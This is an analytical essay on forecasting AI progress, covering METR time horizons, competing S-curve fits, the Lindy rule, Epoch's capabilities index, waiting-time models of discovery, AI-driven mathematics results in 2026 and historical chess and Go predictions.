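Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-curve explained METR's numbers at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the 15 models that had set records on the original tasks, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

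A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's scores just before and just after that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so this curve implied a ceiling of only about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 289 minutes on the same tasks in December, seven weeks before the date on the paper, though that score was very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, scored 11 hours 59 minutes on the enlarged set of tasks.

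The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) called this a debunking in real time. The simple S-curve did fail quickly, partly because of how Ge and colleagues fitted it. They minimised the error in minutes, so a miss of ten minutes counted the same for GPT-5 as for GPT-2, whose time horizon was a few seconds. The handful of models from 2025 therefore determined nearly the whole curve. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the time horizons, which gives each doubling equal weight. Measured in minutes, the S-curve had a much smaller error than METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods minimised different errors.

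The same paper contains a more interesting model, which the new scores did not refute. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language models and one for reasoning training. In this model, the first curve was already levelling off when the second began to rise, and their product looked like one continuous exponential, as with the airspeed record. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for the language models and June 2026 for reasoning, after which progress would flatten unless somebody found another breakthrough of similar size.

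This model and METR's exponential give nearly the same projection until about 3 July 2026, so a result from an AI model released in February could not show which was more accurate. METR made the last addition to its chart before the two projections separated. It added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026 and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

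METR had rejected an S-curve from the start, arguing that growth had shown no sign of slowing and that small changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available. The table of ceilings above shows the same problem. But if early data cannot locate a ceiling, they also cannot rule one out. Ge and colleagues concede that continued exponential growth is plausible, and say they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are.

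*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also forecasts a slowdown. It attributes the recent speed of growth to the rising share of compute that companies use for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. That share can rise quickly while it is small, but it cannot exceed 100%. The post therefore predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, rather than stop. Outsiders could check this explanation if companies published how they divide their compute.

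### Criticisms of the measure

Some critics think both sides read too much into the scores. METR's own staff have made many of these objections. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the original researchers, notes that Opus 4.5's score of 4 hours 49 minutes had a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

Long tasks are scarce and expensive to make. According to *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), only 14 of the original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range where most of 2025's progress happened. The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the rest. Checks on shorter tasks suggest that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

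A few tasks can therefore change a model's time horizon a lot. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, most models' time horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from four machine learning problems. Anthropic said that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the model is just good at that kind of task. Opus 4.6's time horizon was more than double that of a model ten weeks older on the full set, but about a third longer on the private tasks, which is close to what a doubling every 196 days would give.

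The result also depends on the type of task. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. One of its researchers put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Most of these faults affect trend extrapolation less than they seem to. If every score were double its true value, the doubling time would be the same. Going from a few seconds to several hours takes a dozen or more doublings, and a factor-of-two error amounts to only one of them. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has raised this possibility for 2025. If the estimated lengths of the long tasks are consistently too high, part of the recent acceleration is not real.

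METR's method also assumes that every tenfold increase in human time is an equal step in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026). They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks directly from which of 26 AI systems had solved it, then compared difficulty with human time.

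The relationship was close to METR's assumption over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes a few minutes. A model that advanced from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one that advanced from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two steps are the same size on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this, their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did, and the time horizons of several models from the GPT-4 period changed considerably.

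They do not dispute that the time horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each system's estimated ability on its own scale, without converting it into human time, the result matched METR's chart almost perfectly. This supports the trend but weakens the interpretation in terms of human time, which made the measure popular. The line appears to track some general skill at these tasks, and its labels in minutes and hours are only approximate.

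Searching for a bend is also difficult because nobody knows how difficulty relates to human time beyond about 30 hours. If week-long tasks turn out to be scarcely harder for an AI than day-long tasks, the time horizon will rise sharply without any change in the pace of progress. If they are much harder, the chart will bend even though the systems are improving as fast as before. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues against using the data to choose between growth curves.

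The projected date for a given time horizon depends heavily on which measured trend is extended and from which measured score. The trend in METR's original paper pointed to 2030 for AI systems with a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That horizon is 3.8 doublings above Opus 4.6's score of about 12 hours, so AI systems would reach it in February 2028 if each doubling takes 196 days, or in January 2027 if each takes 89. Starting from the private-task score of 7 hours 11 minutes moves those dates to July 2028 and March 2027.

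Forecasters who were not pessimists also misjudged the pace. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee reviewed month-old forecasts for all of 2026 and found that those on software were already much too conservative.

### The Lindy rule

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander drew a general lesson from the episode. He agrees that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, which people often cite to dismiss forecasts of rapid AI progress, but objects that these critics tend to place the bend at the time they are writing. Successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* did this with solar power, predicting that installations would level off even as they kept growing.

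Alexander prefers to predict the bend from an understanding of what drives the trend. When that understanding is missing, he recommends Lindy's law, under which a process typically lasts about as long again as it already has. If the current period of AI progress is dated from 2019, the law gives about seven more years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two.

The numbers follow from one assumption: that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted *t* years, it will end within the next *s* years only if we are already in the last *s*/(*t* + *s*) of its total life. So

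chance of ending within *s* years = *s* / (*t* + *s*)

With *t* = 7 and *s* = 2, this is 2/9, or 22%. With *s* = 7 it is one half, so seven years is the median, and the trend is as likely to end before then as after. Alexander also calls seven years the average, but under this formula the average is infinite, because a few trends would last an extremely long time.

The rule's result depends heavily on when the trend is taken to have begun. Starting the count at AlexNet in 2012 instead of in 2019 lowers the chance that the trend ends within two years to about 13%. Starting it at the first reasoning models in September 2024 gives a chance of a little over one half, as of mid-2026. All three starting dates are defensible, and choosing between them is much the same as choosing between METR's exponential and the two S-curves of Ge and colleagues. Someone who thinks reasoning training is a separate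 technology should start from September 2024.

People also don't examine trends at random moments. They write about a trend once it has become striking, which may be late in its life. OpenAI's compute trend had lasted about five years when Amodei and Hernandez published it, so the rule would have given it an even chance of lasting five more and a 17% chance of ending within a year. The trend ended almost at once, which isn't unlikely enough to refute the rule, but is the kind of failure one would expect if people notice trends near their peak.

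Another objection to the Lindy rule is that it ignores limits. Under the rule, the longer a trend has lasted, the less likely it is to end in any particular year. That makes sense for a book that has stayed in print for a century, but growth towards a fixed ceiling becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts, because each doubling uses up more of the remaining room. People know a good deal about the money, electricity and chips that training compute depends on, so they are not forecasting from complete ignorance. A forecast that uses this knowledge should replace the rule, as Alexander accepts.

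The rule also estimates only when a trend will change, not in which direction. The change could be an acceleration, like the one METR measured for models since 2024. The rule is most useful for checking predictions of an imminent plateau that come without a reason. Anyone who makes such a prediction is claiming to know something beyond the age of the trend, and should be able to explain what it is.

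### The Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026

After METR's chart ran out of tasks, the best available trend line was the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues, so it can continue after any single benchmark reaches its ceiling, but a point on the index has no everyday meaning.

Up to the spring of 2026, the two measures agreed closely. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found that Anthropic's own version of the index explained more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate strongly. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, from the same firm, uses this relationship to predict a time horizon of 40.3 hours for the launch version of Claude Mythos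 Preview, far longer than METR's tasks could confirm.

The index shows a smaller jump in February 2026 than METR's chart, on which Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to leap ahead. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists the model at 156 points, four more than Opus 4.5 but one fewer than an OpenAI model from the previous December, so Opus 4.6 did not set a record. By late 2026 it ranked 37th.

The trend since September 2024 is about 14 points a year. Extending it from the 157 points of December 2025 gives about 170 for early November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. That is about four points above the trend, or three to four months ahead of it. The previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169, almost exactly on the trend line. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied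 with Claude Fable 5.2.

Four months after the point where the two-part model of Ge and colleagues starts to level off, the index had not levelled off. It is harder to say whether the November scores reflect a steeper slope or two good results in the same month. The current trend is a little over two years old. If it behaves like the costs that Farmer and Lafond studied, about half the variance in a forecast for the end of 2028 would come from not knowing the slope.

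## Why a single discovery is harder to date than a trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index rises fairly smoothly because it combines many teams' results on many tests, and most of their good and bad luck cancels out. The date of a single discovery is harder to predict because its luck isn't averaged out in this way.

The date of a single discovery also depends on conditions that no index tracks. The discovery requires enough compute, data, or other inputs, and usually nobody knows in advance how much is enough. Somebody must also have the right idea, and somebody must pay to try it. The discovery can't happen until all of these conditions are met, so a forecaster can know exactly how fast compute is growing and still get the date wrong by years.

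### One event and a hundred events

In the simplest model of a discovery, the hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If it is *λ*, then

chance of still waiting after *t* years = *e*^(−*λt*)

Suppose a certain kind of discovery comes once in five years on average, so its hazard rate *λ* is 0.2 a year. The median wait is ln 2 / 0.2, or 3.5 years. The wait has about a 5% chance of being under three months and about a 5% chance of being over 15 years, which is 60 times as long. Even a forecaster who knew the hazard rate exactly could not narrow that range.

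If 100 independent lines of research each made such a discovery once in five years on average, together they would make about 100 discoveries in five years, with a standard deviation of √100, or 10. The total would fall between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time. Its standard deviation would be only about 10% of the average, even though each line would be as unpredictable as before.

The lines must be independent for this to work. If they share tools or funders, they will tend to have good and bad years together. With a correlation of just 0.1 between any two lines, the variance of the total becomes

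100 + 100 × 99 × 0.1 = 1,090

and the standard deviation is 33 instead of 10. A trend is a good guide only while nothing hits the whole field at once.

Under a constant hazard rate, a discovery is also never overdue. If the average wait is five years, then after five years without a discovery the expected wait is still five years. People tend to read more into a quiet period than this justifies. *Thoughts on short timelines*, an essay from late 2018, put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 1–2%, partly because nothing comparable to AlphaGo's victory of March 2016 had happened since. If such results came once in five years on average, a gap of that length (about two years and eight months) would occur 59% of the time. If they came once in two years, it would still occur about a quarter of the time. There may not even have been a gap, since the essay's example of a ground-breaking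 result was a system that transfers what it has learned between domains, and OpenAI's GPT had done something like this for language tasks in June 2018.

A better argument in the same essay is that AGI would be "the result of a broad trend, not a specific result". If intelligence is a large collection of skills, progress has to come in many areas, and total progress should be as steady as the rise in the top speed of cars. AGI would then be easier to date than any single discovery, but a forecaster would still have to know how much total progress it requires.

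### Carey's brain-compute milestones

Ryan Carey's 2018 analysis of when the compute trend would become unaffordable also tries to estimate how much compute AGI might need. Carey reasoned that if an AI had a learning algorithm as efficient as the human brain's, with similar data and built-in knowledge, then enough compute to simulate a brain for eighteen years should let it learn roughly what an eighteen-year-old can.

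Published estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain differ enormously, mainly because people disagree about how much detail matters. The lowest that Carey used, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, is 3 × 10¹³ operations a second. The median, 10¹⁸, roughly corresponds to simulating the electrical behaviour of every neuron. The highest, 10²⁵, includes the brain's chemistry. Multiplying each by eighteen years gives the range below. The dates assume that compute grows indefinitely from AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days in October 2017.

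| Brain estimate | Petaflop/s-days for 18 years | Date, doubling every 3.4 months | Date, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 200 | Already passed | Already passed |
| Median | 7 million | Early 2021 | 2041 |
| Highest | 7 × 10¹³ | Late 2027 | About 2088 |

The spread in dates follows directly from the spread in thresholds:

years of uncertainty = doubling time × log₂(highest threshold / lowest threshold)

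An increase from 200 to 7 × 10¹³ is 11.5 orders of magnitude, or 38 doublings. That would take 11 years if the doubling time were 3.4 months and 77 years if it were two years. The formula does not include today's level of compute, so measuring it more accurately would not help.

Fast growth narrows the range of dates only while it lasts. If the fast growth had stopped after 3.7 years, when private money would have run out by Carey's figures, the largest experiment would have just passed the median milestone. If its size had then doubled every two years, it would have taken another 45 years to reach the highest milestone.

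Carey also considered less favourable comparisons. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, or 285 years of play at an hour a game. An AI that learned that slowly would need 16 times the compute of the childhood milestone, or 14 more months on the 2018 trend. Simulating the whole evolution of nervous systems would take between 3 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10³¹ petaflop/s-days. Carey thought AGI would be easier, because human designers would supply most of the algorithm using little compute. Someone less sure of that would face a range of 29 orders of magnitude, which compute would take 27 years to cross at the faster doubling time and nearly two centuries at the slower one.

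The largest known training run, for Grok 4 in July 2025, came within about a fifth of the median milestone, more than four years later than the 2018 trend implied. We can infer little from this about how close AGI is, because nobody knows how the learning algorithms of today's models compare with the brain's.

Knowing the compute threshold would give a forecaster only the earliest possible date for a discovery. Suppose a forecaster knows that compute will be sufficient in exactly four years, but the discovery also needs an idea with a constant hazard rate of 0.2 per year. There is a 55% chance that somebody will have had the idea by then, in which case the discovery can follow at once. Otherwise, the idea will take another five years on average, even though there is already enough compute.

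### Jumps in 38 technological trends

If a big discovery can come at any time, some trends should occasionally jump. The fullest search for such jumps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by the research group AI Impacts, which last updated it substantially in 2020. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs.

AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, so it came 95 years early. A jump of at least ten years counted as substantial and one of at least 100 years as large. The researchers called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out.

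They found that 63 separate events produced 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. Only ten of the events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one substantial jump and 12 had a large, robust one.

These rates overstate how common jumps are in technology generally, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. Even so, only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps, so someone who extended the trend to the next data point would rarely have missed one. But these jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend.

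Two of the trends were from AI, and neither had a substantial jump. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 data point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet's result in image recognition was also only a few years ahead, though AI Impacts had just two years of earlier competition results to compare it with. Measuring jumps in years makes large jumps look small in fast-moving fields. With training compute doubling every 5.2 months, a model would have to use about nine million times the compute the trend predicted to count as ten years early.

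Some of the jumps were foreseeable. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes two that followed from known thresholds. Until 1919, ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly the 1,600 or so miles without stopping. The first to do so crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, so years of gradual improvement appeared in the record in a single day. The second jump came with the intercontinental missile. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first missile to do it was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump.

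No such warning preceded the discovery of high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance at relatively warm temperatures. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). A ceramic unexpectedly reached that limit in 1986, and a related one passed 90 kelvin the next year. Aeroplanes and missiles had a known threshold to reach, the width of an ocean, but nobody had any reason to think there was a threshold to look for in superconductors.

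A jump can also be the start of faster growth. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster should not assume after a jump that progress will return to its old rate.

### Simultaneous invention

Two or more people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. Pretrained language models are a more recent example. ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT appeared within a few months of each other in 2018.

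The usual explanation is that the hazard rate is close to zero for everyone while an essential input is missing, then rises for everyone at once when the input arrives. This would make discoveries easier to date than the constant-rate model suggests.

The faster the hazard rate rises, the easier the discovery is to date. If *H* is the hazard accumulated so far, the chance that the discovery has not yet happened is *e*^(−*H*). That chance falls from 95% to 5% as *H* grows from about 0.05 to 3.0, which is a factor of 58, or 5.9 doublings. If the hazard rate doubles every year from a tiny starting value, *H* does too, and 90% of the probability falls within about six years. With the constant rate of one in five years, the same share is spread over nearly fifteen years.

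But the forecaster has to know when that six-year window falls. If the estimate of the starting hazard rate is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the window moves by ten years. Ripening therefore removes much of the luck from the timing, but the threshold is still unknown. People are much better at recognising ripeness in hindsight, as with pretrained language models.

Simultaneous discovery is also weaker evidence of ripening than it looks. Suppose ten teams are working on a problem, each with a constant hazard rate of 0.2 per year. Once the first team succeeds, there is a 59% chance that at least one of the other nine would have succeeded within the next six months. Near-ties are therefore common in crowded fields. But the constant-rate model cannot explain why so many teams took up the problem when they did, or why nobody had solved it a century earlier.

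The history of the transatlantic telegraph suggests that a lack of money can delay a technology for years after it is technically ready. The first working cable, in 1858, failed after about a month. The second came eight years later, and Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support. The businessman Cyrus West Field appears to have led all five attempts, invested a good deal of his own money and kept founding companies to raise more. Without him, the cable might have come years later, and no measurement of cable technology would have revealed that.

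### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematical discoveries are hard to forecast by any method. Until recently, a proof needed little more than a mathematician with time to think, so forecasters had no steadily growing input to track. They had to rely on the base rate, which is how often mathematicians had solved similar problems.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) gives such rates for several fixed lists of problems. The most useful is a list of 100 open problems that the mathematician Ben Green has circulated since 2018. Mathematicians resolved 13 of its 101 scored entries between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. This is a hazard rate of about 2% a year for a problem that was still open. If that rate stayed constant, the median wait would be 35 years, with a 5% chance of a solution within two and a half years and a 5% chance of waiting more than 150.

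Longer lists of problems give more data but less reliable dates. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and the website that tracks them changed the status of 111 from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier, but nobody had updated the record.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946 (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). By mid-August, METR had counted three problems from its main lists that AI had helped to solve that year, and called this weak evidence that solutions were coming faster.

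Less than two months later the evidence was overwhelming. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to at least 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to an unreleased model. The average solution took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with its public models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The release covered 90 problems from one list of the top 500 in mathematics. The model mostly worked from a single prompt, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

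*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the best measure of the change, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the new results are not just easy counterexamples.

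Luck cannot account for this, and the process that the base rate described no longer existed. Even if the true rate had been four a year, equal to the best year on record, the chance of 32 or more in six months would have been less than one in 10²⁶.

To see why, split the hazard rate into two parts:

hazard rate = serious attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

For most open problems, both numbers had been small and fairly stable for decades. Few people could make a serious attempt, and each attempt could take years. OpenAI's model made thousands of attempts within weeks, and about 9% succeeded. At the rate problems on Green's list were solved, human mathematicians would have needed about five years to solve the same share, though the two sets of problems may differ in difficulty. The solutions also came together because they had a common cause, and totals become unpredictable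 when events share a cause.

Extrapolating the new rate is no safer than extrapolating the old one. At 32 every six months, the remaining 68 problems would be solved in just over a year. But those 68 are presumably harder on average, since an AI has already tried and failed to solve many of them, though the next model may be better. The number of attempts, the chance of success and the number of unsolved problems are all changing at once.

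Progress can speed up even in a numerical record that has been moving slowly. The matrix multiplication exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size, and mathematicians try to prove the lowest value they can. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024, to 2.3713. In August, METR saw no sign of acceleration. OpenAI's October release lowered the exponent to 2.25. The size of that jump depends a good deal on which past period is used for comparison. It equals about 700 years of progress at the rate since 2010, but only about 15 years at the average rate since 1969, which includes a period of much faster progress.

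Forecasters did badly on the Riemann hypothesis. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, in July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus projected a proof in the 2040s, and its projection was still around 2035 just before the proof was announced. Some of the forecasts behind that date were probably stale, because many users do not keep theirs up to date. But forecasters had a public warning in October, when an OpenAI release included a major partial result on the hypothesis. Alpöge's own timeline of the proof starts with an OpenAI announcement from the day of that release and ends 41 days later.

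When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, a Claude model answered 0.05%. The Lindy rule gives a similar figure, 0.07%, for a problem that has been open for 167 years. Both figures would be reasonable if we knew only the problem's age.

On 20 July, a social media user posted an imaginary diary in which the Riemann hypothesis is settled on 21 November 2026, one day after the real announcement. In the same diary, somebody overturns Gödel's theorems the following February. When enough people guess, someone will get the date right, so a single accurate guess is very little evidence that the method works.

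### The spacing of paradigms

Some critics of current AI believe that AGI needs a new paradigm, a change of method as fundamental as the Transformer or deep learning, and infer that AGI must be far away. Scott Alexander disputes the inference in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. In 2026, the Transformer was nine years old and modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, was 16. By the Lindy rule, the median wait is nine years for another advance as large as the Transformer and 16 years for one as large as deep learning.

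The same rule gives a 25% chance after a third of that time, which is about three years for an advance as big as the Transformer and five for one as big as deep learning. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks a new paradigm is essential should allow a 25% chance that one arrives within three to five years.

Alexander answers two objections. The first is that the easy ideas may already be gone. Alexander replies that fields usually recruit more researchers as they grow, and that AI has done so unusually fast. The second is that a new idea may take years to produce results, as the Transformer did before ChatGPT. Alexander attributes most of that delay to the time it took to build up computing power, which a new method could now use immediately.

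This argument works as a reply to critics who treat "needs a new paradigm" as meaning "not for decades", since someone who cannot date a discovery has no grounds for ruling out an early one. The 25% figure is much less secure because it rests on the age of a single past event. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered neural network, in 1967, 43 years before deep learning. At a constant hazard rate of one in 43 years, reaching a 25% chance would take 12 years instead of five.

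The list was also drawn up in hindsight and includes only the steps that led to today's language models. Researchers produced many other ideas in those decades that looked fundamental but led nowhere. An advance as big as the Transformer might therefore arrive when expected and not be the one AGI needs. If AGI needs two such advances, one after the other, each with a constant hazard rate and a median wait of nine years, the chance of getting both within nine years is 15%, compared with 50% for one.

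Alexander's other argument does not depend on the spacing of past paradigms. He argues that companies have little reason to bet on new methods while larger language models keep improving. If that improvement stopped, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying out proposals they already had, and progress would resume. This assumes that one of the proposals would work, which is an assumption about the hazard rate that the dates of past paradigms cannot support.

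The results in mathematics give some reason to expect faster discovery in AI research too, but they come from a field where a computer can check whether an answer is right. METR found less evidence from AI research itself when it looked in August 2026. In one public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. AI had contributed five of the improvements, but these made up a fairly small share of the total progress, and METR could not tell whether the pace had changed. METR also noted that AI companies may be making such discoveries faster and keeping them secret.

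## Three breakthroughs compared with the trends before them

Models of waiting times explain why a forecaster can miss a discovery by years. The public record is good enough to check how large the misses were in three cases: AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol in 2016, the pretrained language models of 2018, and AlphaFold 2's predictions of protein structure in 2020. Chess is a useful comparison because people had tried since the 1960s to predict when a computer would win, and extending a trend line worked fairly well.

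### Chess ratings and Deep Blue

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, then

stronger player's expected score / weaker player's expected score = 10^(*D*/400)

A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available game points, and one rated 400 above should score about 91%. As *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) points out, a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's. Progress in a game can therefore look linear or exponential depending on whether one plots Elo or this ratio.

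Grace's 2013 review, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the best chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year between 1985 and 2007. The best programs of 1980 were rated around 2,000, and Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was rated about 2,800 in the mid-1990s. At 50 points a year, programs would close that 800-point gap in 16 years, by 1996. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, by 3½ to 2½ according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*.

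That calculation uses a growth rate that Grace measured afterwards, but David Levy made a similar calculation in advance. Levy was a Scottish chess champion who had won a £500 bet that no computer would beat him in a match between 1968 and 1978. In 1986 he extrapolated from the ratings of the best programs since 1967, and the trend reached world champion strength in 1994. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a newsgroup discussion, compares this date with the guesses of 43 computer scientists and strong players at a tournament in 1989. Excluding those who said "never", the mean guess was 2005, and the median seems to have been about 2000. Levy's own guess in 1989 was 2014, twenty years later than the date from his extrapolation.

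So the line was three years early and the median guess three years late, which is hardly a triumph for trend extrapolation. It did do much better than Levy's intuition. (In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, from February 2016, Levy recalls an article of his that predicted 1997 exactly. He may well have published more than one date.)

Robert Hyatt, a chess programmer, had guessed 2000 in that poll. By 1993 he had moved his guess to 2010–2020, because programs could not judge whether an isolated passed pawn was an asset or a liability. Such a pawn can win the game or tie up the pieces defending it. Hyatt was right about this weakness, but Deep Blue still won in 1997.

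Chess was predictable largely because programs could turn more computing power into better play. Grace cites an estimate that a program needed about six times the speed to look one level deeper, and that each level added about 200 points. That is 77 points per doubling of speed, so hardware that doubled in speed every two years would add almost 40 points a year by itself. The gains shrank at higher levels, and Grace thinks better software must have contributed to the progress. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) also mentions a handful of good ideas, but stresses a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore.

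The exact date still involved some luck. Deep Blue and Kasparov were tied before the last game. After the match, Levy (1997) concluded only that Deep Blue was among the world's top four players. The smooth chart AI Impacts uses also leaves out special-purpose machines like Deep Blue, because it ranks programs running on standard hardware.

### Go ratings and AlphaGo

Amateur Go players measure strength in ranks called dan. One rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player starts with on the board. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year, though unevenly. In one series of matches against strong young players, the record improved by four stones in one year and then not at all in another three years.

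More computing power made progress in chess predictable, but it did not always help in Go. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors did little for Go programs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. In 2006 programmers adopted a new search method that could use more computing power, and progress became rapid. The program Zen held a 3-dan rating on a popular Go server in August 2010. It reached 5 dan less than a year later, according to yoyoma's forum post *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, and *Computers reach 6d on KGS* announced 6 dan in March 2012.

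The second post included a poll on when a program would hold a 7-dan rating consistently. Of 27 voters, 22 said within two years. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) reports that a version of Zen briefly held 7 dan in January 2016, nearly four years after the poll. The voters were enthusiasts extending a steep, recent trend by one step, and most still predicted the milestone about two years too early.

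Forecasts of when a program would beat the best humans varied much more.

| Forecaster | When | Basis | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Hearn | 2008 | Growth in hardware | 2040 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | Trend in strength | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | Judgement | About 2024 |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | Judgement | 2020 at the latest |
| David Levy | 1994 to 2016 | Judgement | About 2035 |

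Hearn, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, estimated how long Go programs would take to reach a professional's level, starting from a match in August 2008 in which the program MoGo beat a strong professional with a nine-stone handicap. With twice the computing power, MoGo won 63% of games against its previous version, an improvement equivalent to about half a stone. A full stone therefore required four times the power, or about four years of Moore's law. The professional thought that a game at eight stones would be hard, so Hearn multiplied eight stones by four years and got 32 years to reach that professional's level. Hearn found this surprisingly long compared with an intuitive guess of ten years, and thought that better algorithms might save a decade. The ten-year guess was much closer, since extrapolating from the growth of one input works poorly when most of the progress comes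 from another.

Levy had a good argument for 2035. Strong Go players often cannot explain why a position is good, so a programmer has no rules to copy from them. AlphaGo did not need such explanations because DeepMind trained its networks first to imitate moves from a large collection of human games and then through self-play.

Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, made his guess of about ten years in *Wired*. That guess became the standard evidence that AlphaGo had shocked the experts, and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* (2016) also says that people had expected such a win to take at least another decade. Brundage knew of no proper survey behind these claims. He also notes that progress had slowed in the years before AlphaGo, so anyone looking at Go programs in 2014 had some reason for pessimism.

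AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, although Fan won two of five informal games at a faster pace. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1.

How far AlphaGo was above the trend depends on how one counts the hardware. DeepMind's largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs, while the small teams behind most other programs used a few dozen processors at most. Brundage points out that AlphaGo with a single GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. More hardware raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 Elo points to well over 3,000. Going from one GPU to 280 is 8.1 doublings, so AlphaGo gained roughly 100 points per doubling. Grace had reported about the same figure for Go programs of 2008, so AlphaGo seems to have benefited from extra hardware about as much as older programs did.

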